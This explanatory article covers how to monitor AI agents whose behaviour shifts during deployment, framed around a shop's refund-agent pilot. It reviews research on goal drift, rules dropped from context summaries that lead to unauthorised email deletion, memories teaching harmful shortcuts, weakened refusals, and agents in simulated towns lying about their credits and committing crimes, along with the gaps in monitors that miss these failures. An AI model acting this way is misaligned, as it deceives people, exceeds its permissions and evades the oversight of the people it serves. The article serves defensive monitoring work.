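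Adding new data to an indicator's statistical baseline can hide a change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes how data from after a change enter the reference pool and make later data look typical. The paper's monitor avoids this by ranking each new case against a fixed reference sample. But a sample gives only an estimate of normal behaviour, so the monitor must allow for error. With 1,000 refunds from the first five days and 95% confidence, the paper's simplest formula gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05)/2,000), or 0.043. Ranks run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5 when nothing has changed, so the monitor cannot reliably gather evidence of a shift that moves the average by less than 0.043.

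A fixed baseline also preserves any fault present from the start, such as the double payments for late parcels. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts*, a guide for health service staff, recommends freezing a baseline only if its data show no unusual variation. Five days of data from a new agent may not be enough to tell whether variation is unusual.

### Resetting the baseline after an approved change

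Hospitals face a similar problem when they improve a service and their old control limits no longer fit. NHS Education for Scotland advises staff to keep the old limits until there is enough evidence of a lasting, fundamental change. In Australia, the Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart* likewise recommends testing an improvement before setting new limits. The equivalent for an agent is to set a new baseline only after somebody has approved a specific change and logged the evidence for it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents, follows a similar procedure for its reference examples. Users label its alerts as right or wrong, and the software tests the old and proposed sets before it replaces the old one.

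*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single memories. Its system treats each lesson an agent draws from a task as a hypothesis and tries it out temporarily. By default, it tests the lesson on 8 cases where it should help, 16 where it might wrongly apply, and 16 that the agent already handles well. In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 lessons. Another 101 helped in the cases they were meant for but failed the other tests. They failed in 23% of the cases designed to expose wrong use. Removing those cases from the procedure raised the share of accepted updates that were harmful from 3.6% to 10.6%.

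Testing 380 lessons this way, with 40 cases per lesson and each case run with and without the lesson, takes 30,400 runs, about five times the number of refunds in the whole pilot. Such testing also works only where software can check the result.

Tang and colleagues compare each lesson with the current agent and tolerate an average loss of up to one percentage point on cases it already handles, so small losses can add up. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only had to be nearly as good as the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. Each update lowered one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. At that rate, both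 measures are down five points after eight updates. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version allowed this decline.

When Feng and colleagues tested updates that alternately improved and deteriorated, comparing each one with the first version let the software lose most of its gains, because a poor update could still match the original. Requiring each update to hold up against all earlier approved versions controlled this decline but was stricter than necessary in some conditions. With the alternating updates, comparison with the latest version gave the best average performance. The study assumed that the patient population stayed the same, but a shop can't assume that its customers will stay the same after the holidays.

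Approval also has to cover everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, warns that individually reasonable updates can add up to behaviour that nobody authorised. In a small experiment with five tasks, Tallam rewrote an agent's description of itself to make the agent more decisive, let it gather memories, and then restored the original description. A model judge scored the agent's decisive style at 2 before the change, 7 after it, and 5.4 when the old description was back but the new memories remained, so about two-thirds of the change persisted. A shop that logs only the agent's written instructions could therefore restore the approved text and still have an agent that behaves differently from the one it approved.

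### An unchanged copy on the same cases

A team can also keep a copy of the agent from the first day and give it the same cases as the learning agent. If only the learning agent gets worse, its memories are probably the cause. If both make more mistakes, the cause is probably something else, such as an increase in complicated claims.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used such copies to study personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The learning agents completed 47.2% of 720 test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. The learning agents also failed the safety criteria in 43.9% of these tests and the copies in none, partly because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the copy stayed safe and the learning agent failed. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, the learning agents failed 1,105 times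 (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%).

In 514 of those attempts only the learning agent failed, but in 242 only the copy did. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence that learning did harm. Even identical agents often disagree. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) ran the same game-playing agent twice with an empty memory, and its moves differed in 46.7% of positions. Loading memories raised this to between 59.8% and 78.2%. But the number of successful results differed by only four between the two empty-memory runs, out of 1,756 positions. Comparing the number of successes is much less noisy than comparing actions. A team should run two unchanged copies at least once to learn how much they differ.

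For the refund agent, the useful cases are those where one version is right and the other is wrong. If there are 20 of these and the learning agent is wrong in 15, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the two versions were equally accurate. If 3% of refunds are like this, the shop needs about 670 refunds, or a little over three days, to collect 20. Staff also have to grade both versions' answers, and the shop has to pay to run two agents.

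The copy must also stay unchanged. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' saved skills, gives each memory-free run a new session, workspace and memory store, and writes nothing back afterwards. The supplier can still replace the model behind both versions, and the comparison will miss any change that affects both in the same way, which may happen. The copy also has to run in shadow mode, where customers reply only to the live agent, so the comparison becomes less reliable later in a conversation.

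Even a clean comparison with an unchanged copy doesn't show whether the learning was good, because the unchanged copy may itself be wrong. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, the static agents were in effect unchanged copies, and they were wrong about most of the changing questions. The comparison also doesn't show which memory caused a problem. To test a particular memory, as Das and colleagues point out, a team needs a copy that differs from the learning agent only in that memory.

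### Judging results instead of resemblance

The remaining option is to let the agent change freely and set a fixed limit on its errors. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, did this for image classifiers that keep adjusting to new images. Their monitor raises an alarm when the average error since the start credibly exceeds the original error by more than a tolerance, typically five percentage points. On satellite images from later years, the error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance, so the monitor raised no alarm. On badly corrupted images, it raised one within 25 steps. It also detected a classifier that had adjusted so far that it put every image in the same class.

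Correct answers usually arrive late or never, as Liu and colleagues note, so Schirmer and colleagues used the classifier's own uncertainty as a substitute. This worked for most methods of adjustment, but it failed to reveal severe deterioration in classifiers that adjusted only their final layer, and the researchers had to find another substitute. A refund agent would need its own substitute, which the shop could check only with the correctly labelled cases it lacks. *WATCH* (2025) offers a partial alternative, a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the mix of cases, raises alarms about harmful changes and helps to diagnose them.

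An average that runs from the first day is also slow to reflect a late decline in performance. Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong for 20 days and 6% after that, and the shop's limit is 3%. Even with perfect labels, the running average takes almost seven days to cross the limit, during which the agent handles more than 1,300 refunds. A shorter averaging period would react faster but give more false alarms. Because the limit stays at 3%, the higher error rate would not become the new baseline.

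A limit on errors also cannot replace the fixed limit on identity checks, because an agent that skips the checks causes no errors in a week when every customer happens to be honest.

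## Laboratory experiments on single agents that change as they work

Alarms and unchanged copies are worth using only if agents change while they work. In the laboratory, researchers can vary one way of adapting at a time and repeat the same situation dozens of times. They have produced harmful changes through context, memory, retraining, tools and saved procedures. But some models hardly changed, and several of the most alarming results come from models that are now old.

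### Goals and rules in a growing context

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each agent a goal, such as keeping its portfolio companies' emissions low. Each simulated quarter, the agent received news and prices and traded shares. The researchers also sent it emails and articles that favoured the opposite goal, profit, but never told it to switch. Their drift score measures how far the share of the budget that went into suitable companies falls below the share in an undisturbed run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

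The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 steps. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal removed nearly all of this drift.

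In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps as a means to an end, then return to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, and even after more than 90,000 tokens it had only a slight tendency to keep old shares it should have sold. The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones, so an indicator that counts only wrong actions would miss much of the drift.

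Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the context or its contents caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents drift because they imitate their earlier behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The test is also extreme, because an agent that copies random strings cannot trade and so gets the maximum drift score.

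*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step task with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted, while GPT-4o mini did. The researchers then had each newer model take over a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to bring the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably. When the inherited history included a change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably.

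In another test, the agents continued from their own history. After the agents had sought profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

These results suggest that if the supplier replaces the model or the shop changes its policy during a pilot, the new configuration may pass every test on fresh cases and still continue in the old manner in conversations already under way. The shop can check for this by also testing it on half-finished cases, including some that the old model handled badly. The effect of a bad history depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients first, most models recovered from GPT-4o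 mini's mistakes. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

An agent can also stop following some of its rules while still pursuing its goal. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a simulated server fault to investigate and asked for a detailed report after 5 to 25 turns. Of eight formatting rules, three required something, such as quoting the incident number, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 always quoted the number, but it obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and only 33% at turn 16. Of the three other models with results for each rule, Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B showed the same asymmetry, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules in 363 trials.

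A ban on bullet points is a weak substitute for a serious prohibition, since models strongly tend to use them in reports. Still, the asymmetry affects which indicators to choose. A shop that checks whether every reply includes a case number learns little about whether the agent still avoids promising delivery dates. Gamage also found that adding 20 long descriptions of cloud tools made violations more frequent. In the two models with a suitable control, neutral descriptions of similar length produced at most 38% of this effect. Like the experiments by Arike and colleagues, this suggests that the contents of a context matter more than its length.

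There is also evidence that drift levels off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three open models (LLaMA 3.1 8B, LLaMA 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B) play customers in simulated shop and airline conversations. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1. The gap fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing. Reminding the models of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered that level. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, it fell from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 on the researchers' scale.

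This counts against the idea that every conversation deteriorates without limit, but the conversations lasted only about ten turns. The researchers also infer a restoring force because large gaps tended to shrink at the next turn. Random scatter produces the same pattern, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. A steady gap can also be harmful if it means the agent breaks a rule equally often at every turn.

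### Rules that disappear from summaries

Most agent software condenses a long run by asking a model to summarise the work so far and then continuing from the summary, which engineers call compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. After the summary, when the user only asked it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions.

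Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the instruction. Of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it, 28 (37%) ended in unauthorised deletions, compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 but did not fully restore the earlier behaviour.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model faced nine requests that a rule prohibited, three times per condition. While the rule was visible, no model broke it. After one summary, the models broke it in 30% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Model judges checked the summaries in 81 attempts. The agents broke the rule in 40% of the attempts where the summary left it out and in none where the summary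 kept it. Over four successive summaries, the overall violation rate rose to 78%.

Most of the violations were of rules that a company makes for itself. After a summary, the agents broke such rules in 50% of attempts, and a $100 limit on purchases in 43%. They violated general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, in only 6%, because models often refuse requests to violate these norms even without a rule. The refund agent's $100 limit is a company rule, so having the payment tool reject larger sums is safer than relying on the agent's instructions.

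The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. Chen combined three models in both roles, with 15 attempts per combination. The agents broke between 7% and 13% of the rules when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and between 33% and 93% when DeepSeek or Claude wrote them. A supplier that changes its summarising software could therefore change an agent's behaviour without changing the agent's own model. Chen deliberately used short summaries, which makes the losses larger. With a 15-word limit, 23% of the rules survived and the agents broke 28%, compared with 88% and 7% at 300 words.

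In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer and more realistic work, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores hardly depended on how early the software began to summarise. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers with the earliest summaries and about 0.60 with later ones. The samples are small, with two runs per task and setting, but the results are important evidence against the idea that summaries generally ruin an agent's work.

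The programming tasks had three rules against cheating, and the agents' summaries left out more of them over time. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. A company could therefore see stable task scores for a whole pilot while its rules disappear from the agent's context. The experiment does not show that the missing rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

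Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries preserved 81% of the users' instructions. The average was 17% in the main tests by Wang and colleagues, who inserted instructions into long existing conversations and mostly used small or open models. The summaries of the real sessions still dropped 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those about what to build.

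Keeping the rules separate from the summary largely solved the problem in these experiments. When Chen reinserted each rule word for word after every summary, violations fell to zero. Wang and colleagues used software to extract the user's instructions and append them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of the instructions. A pilot team can also search every summary for the required rules, to catch any that are missing before the agent acts on the summary.

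### Memories of successful work

Shao and colleagues ran the experiments on the service agent that learned to link refunds with good ratings. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, handled simulated customers for 100 rounds and was given ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly became unsafe at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. With only ten queries per check, one changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points, so smaller changes may have occurred earlier without being detected.

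To compare more models, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. In 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, the memories suggested that a shortcut had earned good feedback. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models acted on them against the interests of the customer or the company in more than 60% of cases. Without memories, none of the seven models did so in any case, which shows that the memories caused the change. But the researchers had deliberately chosen memories that favoured harmful shortcuts, so 60% is not an estimate of how often ordinary memories do harm. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

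Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents write their own notes on harmless web or household tasks only. They then tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four Qwen3 models on three collections of harmful requests. In all 21 combinations of model and collection, the agents carried out more harmful requests with the notes than without them. On one collection of browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

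A longer context does not explain the increase. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser requests when it updated its notes continuously, but 38%, almost the same as at the start, when the researchers replaced the notes with instructions of the same length. Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes record how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Part of the increase reflects greater skill, however. In 39% of the household cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became unsafe, the notes mainly helped it produce output in the right format, so it completed requests it had previously failed to carry out.

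The harmful rate rose early and stayed high. In a longer test of about 800 steps, safety declined further. Adding records of refused requests prevented most of the increase but made the agents refuse more harmless tasks. Similarly, a shop that tries to correct a generous refund agent by filling its memory with rejected claims could make it reject valid ones.

### Retraining, tools and saved procedures

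Retraining produced a more gradual change. Shao and colleagues followed two small, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as they invented programming exercises and trained on them for 200 steps. The researchers tested the models on harmful requests every ten steps, and the share of safe answers declined during training. Safety can decline even when the exercises contain nothing harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Another small model, which trained itself to operate a computer, stopped avoiding phishing websites.

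To test tool reuse, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records. It later used the same tool on medical records, where it left in the ages and postcodes that can identify a patient. These results show that saved tools can be dangerous, but not that reuse makes agents worse, because the study did not test agents that write a new tool each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge, so its lowest failure rate should be treated with caution.

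Saved procedures can do harm even when each step looks harmless. Shao and colleagues used software to improve a programming workflow over 20 rounds, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. The best version made three attempts at each task, then combined them or selected from them. When the request was harmful, this favoured the most complete answer, which was often the most harmful one. The system refused 36.3% of harmful requests before the changes and 5.6% afterwards. A company that checked only programming results would have approved the new workflow.

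The tool and workflow experiments measured safety at only one or two points in time, so they do not show how quickly the risk developed. Chen and colleagues, whose survey of self-evolving agents covers 683 papers, call for repeated measurements as an agent adapts.

### The shapes of change and the length of a pilot

Some long runs collapse without an obvious cause. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and these rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly linked to the model's context window filling up.

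The table compares the experiments that followed a change over time. None of them includes models released in the autumn of 2026.

| Change | Shape | Most recent models tested | What a pilot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries lose rules | Builds up with each summary | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Runs long enough for several summaries |
| Memory teaches a harmful shortcut | Sudden, after one incident | Qwen2.5-72B over time; GPT-5 in single tests | Deliberate tests of misleading successes |
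| Notes on harmless work weaken refusals | Early rise, then a high level | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | A comparison with an agent without notes |
| Self-training weakens refusals | Gradual | Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters | The same safety tests after every update |

The number of days in a pilot is a poor measure of how far an agent has moved along any of these paths. A refund takes a few steps, so the agent may handle 6,000 of them without needing a summary. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the GPT models needed an average of 15 to 28 summaries per run at the earliest setting. A shop that wants to give its agent longer jobs after the pilot has to include such jobs in the pilot, because adding more days of short cases would not help.

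A pilot can reveal a sudden change only if the incident that triggers it occurs. If one refund in 2,000 could teach the agent a harmful shortcut, there is a 5% chance that a pilot of 6,000 cases includes no such refund. If it is one in 10,000, the chance is 55%. Even if the incident occurs, it may come on the last day. Instead of waiting for it, the shop can give a test copy of the agent a high rating for a wrong refund and watch what it does next.

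Longer pilots make gradual changes easier to detect. Suppose the share of wrong refunds rises steadily from 2% to 3% over 30 days, and staff find every error. They would count about 20 errors in the first five days and 30 in the last five. The standard deviation of the difference is about √50, or 7, so a difference of 10 could easily be due to chance. If the pilot ran for 60 days and the rise continued at the same pace, staff would count about 40 errors in the last five days. The difference of 20 would be 2.6 standard deviations, which chance alone would rarely produce.

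When a change levels off early, extending the pilot adds little, and the new level can be mistaken for normal behaviour. If each step in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues corresponds to one refund, the refund agent would complete their 800 steps in four days. A baseline from the first five days would then already include most of the damage, so the shop could find it only by comparing the agent with a copy that has no memories.

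## Experiments on behaviour that appears only in groups of agents

Comparing an agent with a copy that has no memories can reveal what that agent has learned, but not what happens when several agents work on the same cases. For some late parcels, both the refund agent and the goodwill agent can pay the customer, although the shop wants exactly one payment. If each agent pays in half of these cases, independently of the other, a quarter of the customers get money twice and a quarter get nothing. Each decision looks ordinary in the logs. Someone who knows both decisions can tell whether the customer got the right amount, but knowing only one doesn't help, because the chance is 50% whether that agent paid or not.

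Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call this synergistic information, which the parts hold only jointly. Here the two decisions together carry one bit of information about the outcome, and each alone carries none. Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour should be called emergent only if it carries synergistic information about results that matter for the task. This is a sensible minimum, but such a group-level measure can reveal a joint failure without showing that the agents interact, since the two agents in the example never influence each other.

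To attribute a behaviour to interaction, an experiment also needs a comparison with agents that do the same work without contact, because copies of one model may act alike anyway. It needs repeated runs too, because a single run cannot show whether a pattern recurs or is an accident. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the same world of 50 chatting agents from identical starting conditions. In every run, contacts narrowed to a few lasting pairs. Some of the same pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance would predict, even after allowing for some agents being more sociable than others. In the other configurations tested, with different models or personalities, recurring pairs did not exceed this stricter baseline.

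### Conventions and majorities

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24 copies of one model. In each encounter, both agents picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and its instructions described a game between two players without mentioning a group. The researchers measured how often the letters matched and which letter the group settled on, in 20 to 40 runs per model. With each of the four models tested, the groups came to agree on a single letter.

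When the only options were the letters Q and M, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M, although agents without memories chose it 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third encounter, the figure was 56.3%. The bias came from how the model used its history. After two failures, in which an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents leaned towards M, the others met it more often, and each match reinforced it. In the logs, agents simply tend to repeat what worked and switch after a failure.

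Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offer the simpler explanation that the agents might be reproducing textbook results from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, counters that every model they questioned assumed it had a single partner. If agents had stuck to their first success, different pairs would have kept different letters. Recognising the game also gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. The reply is convincing about the bias but less so about the agreement, to which prior knowledge may well have contributed. The source of the behaviour hardly matters for a pilot, since agents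 that settle on a bad shortcut do the same damage either way.

The agents' shared model explains more of the behaviour than the shared textbook does. A single agent with certain histories also prefers M, so testing one agent with every short history could have revealed the preference. Interaction between agents produced those histories and multiplied their effect, but a test with an empty memory revealed neither the histories nor their effect.

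Groups can also hold a position that their members would not choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told each of 50 agents what all the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions, A and B. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the chance of choosing A well in almost all cases:

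½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here m runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A; β is the strength of majority-following, and h is the agent's own preference. If β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60% of the time in an evenly split group, but only 6% of the time when 90% of the group supports B. In a group that starts with 90% support for B, that support can rise above 95% and stay there for a long time, although every member mildly prefers A. For the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where this can happen. On one of these pairs, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds, and the group kept its new opinion after those agents had left.

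### Separating interaction from shared causes

Suppose the shop runs two refund agents that share a notebook of past cases, and wants to know whether they influence each other. Over 100 hours of work, it marks each agent as generous in any hour when that agent approves more than 90% of its claims. Half of these hours fall in a period when many customers report faulty kettles.

| Hours | Agent A generous | Agent B generous | Both generous, expected without a link | Both generous, observed |
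|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with many faulty kettles | 40 | 40 | 32 | 35 |
| 50 ordinary | 10 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| All 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 40 |

Each agent is generous in half of all hours, so if their generous hours were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 hours. The observed overlap is 40 hours, an excess of 15. But both agents approve more claims when kettles are faulty, which makes their generous hours overlap even if neither agent influences the other. The shop therefore calculates the expected overlap separately for hours with and without faulty kettles, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 32 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 2, or 34 hours in total. Shared inputs explain nine of the 15 extra hours, and six remain unexplained.

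To check whether six could be luck, the shop shuffles agent B's hours many times within each kind of hour. This preserves B's response to the kettles but breaks any further link with A. An overlap of 40 or more appears in about 7 of 10,000 shuffles, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If generosity comes in long streaks, shuffling single hours exaggerates the evidence, so the shop should move whole blocks of hours instead.

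The remaining excess may still have a shared cause that nobody recorded. Two copies of one model can misread the same phrase, or the supplier can update both overnight. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Form Without Function* (2026) found that posting volume and upvote rates changed with the platform's instructions, while a uniform vocabulary and a flattering tone persisted and probably came from the models. An observer could mistake any of these for social norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts a change as socialization only if sustained interaction caused it, rather than the agents' own drift or outside events. The shop can test for a shared cause by giving shadow copies of both agents the same cases but separate notebooks. If the excess disappears, the shared notebook probably caused it.

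Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied a more general test to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents saw neither each other's guesses nor the group's size, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents adjust their guesses the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent was assigned a personality, and 200 with personalities and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

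One of Riedl's measures takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error and subtracts how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next error. A positive result suggests information that exists only at the level of the group. Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One mixed up the agents' identities, and the other shifted their guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke the alignment between agents. The evidence pooled over all groups was very strong (p < 10^−16) and held against a baseline with no coordination. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance test, no more than chance would produce, so a company with one group of agents could not use this measure as an alarm.

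The shared model and prompt do not fully explain the result, but shared feedback plays a large part. The groups told to think about others behaved much more predictably as a whole, mainly because the agents aligned themselves with the common signal. In this game that counts as interaction, because the signal comes from the group's own guesses. In a refund pilot, a wave of faulty kettles would also align the agents, and a test that shifts their actions in time would wrongly show coordination. The shop therefore has to compare hours with similar conditions. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three versions, so more coordination did not necessarily mean better results.

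### Markets with a known best result

In a market experiment, researchers can calculate the best possible result in advance. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers traded one item each per round. Every buyer had a private maximum price and every seller a private minimum, from $0.75 to $3.25. Agents took turns at random to post offers, and a trade happened whenever an offer met the best one on the other side. In theory, six trades at $2.00 produce the largest total gain, $7.50. Human traders in a 1962 experiment came close to the $2.00 price within five rounds.

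The researchers ran ten such markets with each of three models. GPT-5.4 mini did best, and its share of the possible gain rose from 79% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 67%, and in its worst round it achieved 36%, or $2.70 of the possible $7.50. Its agents kept improving their offers by one cent and often failed to close a deal. Each offer is defensible for an agent told to maximise its profit, and the loss is visible only in the total gain.

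Individual stubbornness is enough to explain this, without any coordination between agents. Similarly, Struski and colleagues point out that high prices, which researchers often read as a sign of collusion, can also arise when agents fail to reach the competitive price even without colluding. A team that suspects collusion would have to show that prices fall when the agents cannot observe one another.

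Small habits of individual agents can also change who profits. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market with agents for both customers and businesses, all models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. As a result, replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A single purchase from a quick seller looks normal, but thousands of them give sellers a reason to compete on speed instead of quality.

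### Worlds that differ only in the model

In *Emergence World*, the company Emergence AI placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). The researchers varied the model and kept everything else the same, including the roles, rules and more than 120 tools. The agents could talk, trade credits and vote on new laws. They could also punch, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited it. An agent that ran out of energy died. The researchers used eleven group-level indicators, including survival, crimes, votes and the distribution of wealth.

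| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose, then levelled off | 12 |

The town with no crimes had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told others it had no credits left and asked for some, while the ledger showed it still had credits. The message alone looks like an honest request, so the researchers had to compare it with the ledger. In the mixed town, a model judge flagged 28 deceptions, but only 12 were confirmed, and some of the false ones were truthful reports of theft or arson.

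Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and got similar overall outcomes, which supports the conclusion that the model matters a great deal. However, the figures come from one run per town, and the models were cheaper versions. The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that prompts, memory, tools and incentives also matter.

The evidence that agents changed one another is weaker. Violations made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed one, and the researchers attribute the drop to the better-behaved majority. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the all-Grok town collapsed so early that the two figures cover different lengths of time. The researchers also report a slight rise among Claude agents, from zero to 0.04%, but this was three violations, all by one agent, in 8,168 actions. No agent lived in a town alone,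 so the study cannot separate a model's response to the town from its response to its neighbours.

### From simulations and small pilots to wide use

Such experiments show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often a shop should expect it. The letter game rewards agents for agreeing, and agents in the towns can die, but neither condition applies to refund agents. None of these simulations included real customers, who might tell their friends which wording gets a refund, or notice that they were paid twice and order again. Only a pilot with real users can show how people and agents respond to each other.

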